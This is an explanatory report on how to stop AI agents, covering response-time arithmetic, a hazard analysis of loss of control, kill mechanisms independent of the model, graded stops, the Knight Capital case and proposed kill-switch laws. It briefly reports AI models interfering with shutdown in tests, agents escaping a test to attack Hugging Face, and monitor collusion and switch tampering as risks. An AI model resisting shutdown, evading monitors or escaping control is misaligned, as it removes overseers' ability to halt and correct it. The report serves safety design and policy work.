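Five-minute credentials reduce the figure to 15,000, as long as the agents cannot renew them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends short-lived credentials for agents where possible.

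Designers can also slow the agents down. To keep the total to 1,000 actions during a ten-minute response, they would have to limit each of the 1,000 agents to one action every ten minutes, which would make the agents almost useless. Delaying only the actions with consequences outside the test or the company slows the agents much less. If these make up 1% of the total, a ten-minute hold delays 600 actions and does not affect the other 59,400. The time until harm is then at least ten minutes, so an eight-minute response satisfies the inequality that every trigger has to meet. However, the gate must identify which actions have outside consequences, and a request that looks like reading a web page may change something on the server that receives it.

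### A hazard analysis for loss of control

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA, the method that traces unsafe commands in a system, to a generic AI company whose agents write code for internal use. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from AI developers' publications and from regulation. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

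They identified six possible losses and eight hazards, and drew a control structure in which an oversight team and the company's engineers can give orders to the agent, while the agent changes the code. They then examined each order, including the order to kill an agent. That order can be unsafe if it comes after the agent has produced harmful output. This can happen without any component breaking, for example because the approval procedure is slow or a warning is stuck in a queue.

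One hazard is that the AI acts faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. The resulting constraint requires the company to respond fast enough for every action that matters to safety. If the company is too slow, it has to notice this and slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until oversight has caught up. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the agent, review everything the agent did in the meantime and change the design before restarting. The requirement to respond fast enough literally compares a response time with the AI's "operational velocity", which is a speed. It makes sense if read as comparing the response time with the time before an action does harm.

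A company may also be unable to shut its AI down safely because too much depends on it. For example, if an agent runs the software that distributes repairs to other systems, stopping the agent also stops the repairs. Carlucci and colleagues require a design that permits shutdown and rollback at every moment. If the company discovers such a dependency, it must restore its ability to shut the agent down before the agent continues with safety-relevant work. If the normal shutdown has already failed and caused losses, the company should use other means, such as ending the agent's process from the infrastructure, isolating the agent from the network or revoking its credentials.

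The study combines STPA with two related methods, one of which treats companies' published safety policies as design documents and looks for gaps. This method showed that the policies name somebody who can extend an AI's deployment early but nobody who can pause or restrict it, though the companies may have such a person internally. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

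The other method is to study how ordinary work weakens safeguards. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken several protections. The result is a slow common-cause failure that a test of the shutdown system on the day of installation would not reveal.

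Carlucci and colleagues had no access to any company's operational data, so they did not confirm that the hazards occur in practice. They do not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, and they give no figures for an acceptable response time in their constraints. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure from the same documents. A language model generated about 250 detailed scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a second instance of the model grouped them into broader types, so the list may be incomplete or skewed. The method for studying gradual weakening assumes that nobody, including the AI, is deliberately working against the safeguards.

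Companies that have the missing data can therefore use the constraints as a checklist. A company could check whether it meets the first constraint by entering its own alert times and numbers of agents into the formula above.

### Stopping without the agent's cooperation

An operator can tell an agent to stop, and usually it will, but the model processes that instruction as text, like the rest of its input. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) notes that prompting a model to behave a certain way does not guarantee that it will. The paper studies conversational systems in settings such as autism therapy and schools, and borrows from robotics the idea of an external layer that can block or override the model's actions. The same reasoning applies to agents that act on computer networks, such as one with access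 to a bank account.

The agent may fail to stop for ordinary reasons. It may be in the middle of a long step and read the instruction only afterwards, or its harness may have crashed. In one scenario from Carlucci and colleagues, an orderly shutdown requires the program to respond, so an unresponsive program can delay it indefinitely. In some laboratory tests, AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. A designer does not need to know why a model might do this, because a switch that works on a crashed program will also work on one that resists shutdown, provided that the agent has no authority over the switch.

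The operating system or the cloud platform should end the agent's process, and the bank should enforce any payment limit. The agent's account must not be able to change the monitor, the log, the list of permitted actions or its own credentials. The monitor should run on another machine under another account.

The information a monitor receives matters as much as its location. OpenAI is expanding systems that read a model's actions together with its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. These systems can detect a plan before the agent carries it out. But the monitored model writes that text, and the monitor is usually a language model too. Carlucci and colleagues list collusion between such similar models as a risk that developers recognise. Records of network connections and account activity, like those behind the alert of 19 July, do not depend on what the model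 writes about itself. They tend to reveal problems later than the chain of thought does, so the two kinds of monitoring complement each other.

The NCSC's interim advice, published on 20 August 2026, makes similar recommendations. Organisations should not rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. They should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the servers that run the model. Where possible, the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model should run separately, and the network should allow only the connections the task requires.

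Each agent should also have its own identity, because an organisation whose agents all share one account cannot shut out one of them without shutting out the rest. The agency advises organisations to name the people responsible for each agent's operation and to monitor higher-risk activity in real time. In a separate statement on the recent incidents, NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that detecting an incident after it has happened will not be enough.

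Formal guidance will replace this provisional advice. Infosecurity Magazine's report gives no time limit for "immediately". It might mean before the next payment for a payment agent, while an hour may be soon enough for an agent that sorts photographs.

### Narrow stops before broad ones

Stopping an agent at the network level can disrupt other users. If a provider disconnects a data centre to stop one customer's agent, it also interrupts every other customer there, perhaps including a hospital's appointment system. Disconnecting it may do more harm than the agent would. Feldgoise and colleagues say that broader measures cause more disruption, and they advise looking for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident.

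Most incidents allow an agent to be stopped in stages. For the payment agent, the company could first hold outgoing payments, then revoke that agent's credentials, then pause every agent on the same task, and cut the network or freeze the machines only if these steps fail. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish a person misusing a commercial AI service from an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge. A provider can often block the person by address or account, but stopping the escaped agent may require several broad measures at once and more coordination among those who control them.

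Whether to try the narrow measure first depends on how likely it is to work and on what happens if it doesn't. Let c be the cost of the narrow stop, C the cost of the broad one, q the probability that the narrow stop works, and D the harm that the agent does during a failed attempt. Trying the narrow stop first is better if

c + (1 − q)·D < q·C.

Suppose the narrow stop costs $10,000 and works four times in five, and the broad one costs $1 million. The company should try the narrow stop first if a failed attempt would allow less than about $4 million of harm. If the narrow stop works only one time in five, perhaps because nobody knows how many copies of the agent exist, that limit falls to about $240,000. Although the figures are hypothetical, the calculation supports using graded stops for a well-understood fault and an early broad stop for an agent whose whereabouts are uncertain.

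Each step also takes time. If a company tries four measures in turn and needs five minutes to see whether each has worked, 1,000 agents could take up to 120,000 actions before the last one succeeds. A timer that starts with the narrow stop can limit this by triggering the broad stop after two minutes unless an independent check has shown that the actions have ceased. The check should use the bank's records or the network traffic, because an agent's own report that it has stopped is weak evidence.

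False stops do harm beyond the lost work. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a mistaken kill order can make staff reluctant to give or obey the next one. A narrow stop that staff can easily undo reduces this harm, so they can use it on weaker evidence.

Narrow stops need preparation, most importantly an up-to-date list of which jobs, accounts and copies belong to each agent. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. In July, OpenAI found the last active version of a model family six days after reporting that all work with that family had stopped.

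The switches may also belong to different organisations. A retailer can run an agent's harness while an AI provider runs its model and a bank handles its payments, so the retailer needs to know in advance whom to call at the other two and what they can switch off. Lawmakers have proposed bills that would require a shutdown capability, but running a drill is the only way to find out how long a full shutdown takes. If 25 minutes pass between the first alert and the last job being halted, a ten-minute hold on outgoing payments is too short.

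## Laws that require a way to stop an AI system

Most companies that run AI agents decide for themselves whether to prepare a way to shut them down. In the EU, however, trading firms have been required since 2018 to be able to cancel all their orders at once. An accident in the United States shows the benefits and limits of such a rule.

### Knight Capital and the duty to cancel orders

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital began using new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician had forgotten to copy the code to one of the eight servers. On that server, a setting meant for the new code activated an old function, which kept sending orders after the customers had got their shares. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found that the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling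 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's software was conventional. Before the market opened, the firm's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. While searching for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

Article 12 of the EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which is the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues they use. They must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so they can stop one algorithm and leave the others running.

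Cancelling orders does not undo trades. An order is only an offer, but once somebody accepts it, the firm owns the shares or owes them. When Knight's server stopped, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. If the first group then fell by 1% and the second rose by 1%, Knight would lose

0.01 × ($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) = $66.5 million

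without a single order in the market. At roughly 1,500 trades a second, a cancellation would also have been out of date almost at once unless somebody had blocked new orders too.

Cancelling orders can increase the risk. If a firm has just bought a million shares and has orders waiting to sell them, the kill function cancels the sell orders and leaves the firm with the shares. Closing every position automatically would require new orders, possibly sent through the faulty software into a market it has already disturbed. The safe state for a trading firm is therefore to have no open orders, send no new ones, and hand over to people who decide how to close the positions.

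### The AI measures and their status

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains the nearest equivalent for AI. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and stop a high-risk AI system, and Article 15 covers robustness, including fail-safe plans. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI built into certain regulated products.

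In the United States, the most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The text is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had drafted it before the disclosure. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*

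Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate by unanimous consent on 16 September, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it by objecting, Anews reports in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Tom Kean Jr. introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September, according to Targeted News Service. On 12 November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described the federal measures as proposals. Any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

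California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom returned to the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026. *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but did not itself require a kill switch.

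Their report proposed that the state should be able to order an emergency shutdown, but its recommendations are not binding unless legislators act. According to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators cannot introduce bills until 7 December, which leaves them little more than two weeks to meet his deadline.

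| Measure | Systems covered | What counts as stopped | Who may order it | Independent of the AI? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading rule | Algorithmic trading by investment firms | Unexecuted orders cancelled | The firm | Not required of the kill function | Yearly self-assessment |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | High-risk uses | A halt in a safe state | The person overseeing the system | Not required | General testing, with no specific test of the stop |
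| AI Kill Switch Act | Expensive models from companies with large AI revenue | Model no longer runs, or users lose access | The company; the Secretary of Homeland Security | Not required | Only an audit after an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act | "Advanced" models sold in the US | Shutdown | The company | Sponsor has described no such duty | Sponsor has described no such duty |
| Newsom's order | Frontier models | An emergency shutoff | Left to the experts | Not specified | Continuing checks by an independent organisation |
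| California's November proposals | Models of large developers | Shutdown, or a milder measure if that is enough | The company; state officials | Not specified in the published summaries | Developers must demonstrate a shutdown |

### Coverage by use or by size

The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so a cheap program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk. A model's power alone does not make it high-risk. Most of the American proposals start from the size of the model or the company. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because small, specialised ones may be just as dangerous.

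The AI Kill Switch Act is open to the same objection. It covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing cloud prices. The company must also earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others, for example as an online service. If officials recalculated the cost whenever prices fell, the law could stop covering a model that was no less capable than before. The bill does direct the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year.

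Unreleased models are a larger gap. A company may have no duty to be able to stop a model it has not yet offered to anyone, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. The bill's list of incidents also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". A regulator could argue that this exclusion does not cover the attack, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

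SB 1047 avoided this problem by defining a full shutdown to include stopping a model's training. The Frontier Act, another bill before the House, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### What counts as stopped

Of these measures, only the EU AI Act uses the engineers' term "safe state". The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". If simply switching a product off is dangerous, its provider would therefore have to design a safer way to stop it. The Act does not define a safe state and leaves that to technical standards and providers.

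The AI Kill Switch Act instead lists actions the company must be able to take: stop inference (running the model to produce outputs), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The bill does not require anyone to find the jobs, payments or accounts that a stopped agent has left behind. Article 12 of the trading rule has the same weakness, since it deals with orders but not positions.

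The bill does ask the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These resemble the reduced capability and fallback controllers used in other industries. But an earlier version may share the flaw that caused the incident, so it is a weaker fallback than a system built differently.

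### Who may order a stop

The EU AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These overseers can act immediately. National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, but this is a product-safety procedure, and the company may have up to 15 working days to comply.

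Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies, but Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND doubts that they would use it. He told Hall that shutting a system down would disrupt a company's operations and put it at a competitive disadvantage, so companies have an incentive not to do it even where a switch is easy to build. The German broadcaster DW similarly says that the AI Kill Switch Act would still rely on the cooperation of profit-seeking private companies.

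That bill would at least let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop after consulting two other senior officials, and a company that disobeyed would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, 25 days of maximum penalties would equal a full year of that revenue, but a much larger company might find the penalty cheaper than a shutdown.

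The timing is less convincing. The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". The bill's criteria for an incident include ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but a system that evades monitoring or pursues a goal its developer did not intend also qualifies, so the Secretary need not wait for harm on that scale. However, companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so an official who first learned of it from the report might be two weeks late.

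California's proposals would allow an order earlier, when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

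According to Saxena, California's power would apply when a developer "cannot or will not" contain its system. The state can force an unwilling developer to act, but if the developer has lost control of its system, someone else, such as the cloud provider, would have to carry out the order. Feldgoise and colleagues add that officials may have to decide how to verify that the measure worked.

### Independence and testing

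None of the texts expressly requires a trigger that works when the AI fails. Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest. It allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but it does not require such plans. A provider could apparently satisfy Article 14 with an on-screen stop button that relies on the AI's own software to process the command, unless the standards or an assessor demanded more.

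The AI Kill Switch Act treats a model that sabotages a shutdown or hides from its monitor as an incident to report, but it does not require companies to build a shutdown mechanism that the model has no authority over. DW mentions fears that future models could bypass a kill switch. Lawmakers could address much of this concern with one sentence requiring that no stop depend on the model, its accounts or any machine it can alter. An engineer would still have to show that a given design met the requirement.

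The testing requirements are also limited. After an order, the department must verify by audit, inspection or other means that the company complied, but nobody has to test the switch at other times. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of its discovery, so a company may have little to gain from looking for defects early. The binding rule is due 90 days after enactment, while the department has 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down.

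Newsom's order was stricter on this point. It asked the experts how an independent organisation could continually verify the switch, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The November proposals require developers to show that they can shut their models down.

The number of demonstrations matters. If a switch has worked in n independent tests and never failed, its probability of failure could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

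p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After a single success, p is 95%, so one successful demonstration proves very little. After a year of successful tests, p is 22% if the tests were monthly and 5.6% if they were weekly. Engineers can do better by testing the parts separately, such as by checking daily that the credentials can be revoked. They also have to repeat the tests when the system changes.

The testers also need some independence from the companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. California's experts suggest licensing the auditors. They also suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose.

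### One universal switch or a stop for each deployment

Many objections concern a switch that would stop a model everywhere. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that a factory can have one big switch for all its machines, but that for AI this is more of an aspiration than a reality. Vermeer calls a global stop almost impossible, but says a local one is "probably technically trivial" if the company controls the servers, since somebody can cut their power or network connection.

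The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a model runs in 100 separate places, and the stop in each place works 99 times in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of stopping every copy is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

For any single deployment, the chance is still 99%. The other 99 copies hardly matter if the problem is one payment agent in a loop, but if an escaped agent can copy itself, one surviving copy may be enough to start again.

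Models with released weights are harder to shut down because an order to the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. SB 1047 therefore limited its full shutdown requirement to models and modified versions that the developer controlled. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials are to consider how companies make weights available, but the Act's duties apply mainly to large companies that host their models for others.

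A duty on each user can cover part of this gap. The EU AI Act exempts some open-source AI, but not high-risk systems, so a hospital or bank that runs a downloaded model for a high-risk purpose would still need a person able to stop it. A criminal group running its own copy would ignore this duty.

Some critics think the word "switch" is misleading. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School described to Hall "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and said that companies without the right policies had "no prayer". Knight Capital, whose employees removed the working code during the crisis, is a good example. This argument supports a broader duty to prepare, but it does not weaken the case for a stop in each deployment.

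### Services that depend on the model

In the Senate, Paul objected to the effect on ordinary uses, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy answered that another study would delay action. Paul's question could have a simple answer for a single prescription program, because the doctor can turn it off and check the drugs by other means. An order that stopped the underlying model everywhere would be harder to cope with, since thousands of doctors' surgeries might have to switch to other checks on the same morning.

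McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* treats the bill as a risk that companies and their suppliers have to consider.

Under the bill's appeal procedure, such a plan may need to last a week. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department then has five days to decide. The order stays in force during that time, even if it was a mistake, though the company could also go to court. A hospital that can manage without the model for only two days needs a different fallback.

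Supporters can point to the bill's graduated measures and its instruction to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. California's proposals would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and to lift the order once the imminent danger has passed. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also mentions slowing a system down, not only shutting it down. These provisions reduce the disruption, but officials can choose a narrow measure only if the company has built one.

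### The switch as a target

An attacker could use a mechanism that stops a widely used model to shut down the services that depend on the model. Another attacker might disable the mechanism before misusing the AI, much as the Triton intruders tried to alter the protective logic of a chemical plant. A mechanism that stops only one deployment has the same weakness, but the damage is smaller because an attacker has to find and break into each mechanism separately.

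Under Nitzberg's suggestion for chips in data centres, each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working if none came. The authorities could therefore stop the chips without the AI's cooperation. But if one central service sent the messages and was available 99.99% of the time, it would still be down for about 53 minutes a year, and any interruption longer than a minute could stop every chip at once. An attacker who blocked the messages could do the same, and one who forged them could keep the chips running after the authorities had ordered a stop.

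Designers could spread the risk by using several signalling services and letting a chip run as long as most of them agree. They could also exempt machines that hospitals or power grids need, though a rogue agent would then have a reason to move to those machines. For a company's own switch, it would help to require two people to confirm a broad shutdown but let one person pause a single agent. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist tampering by outsiders, which should protect a stop function that is part of the system. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no security requirements for the mechanism, so these would have to come from the department's rules or its voluntary standards.
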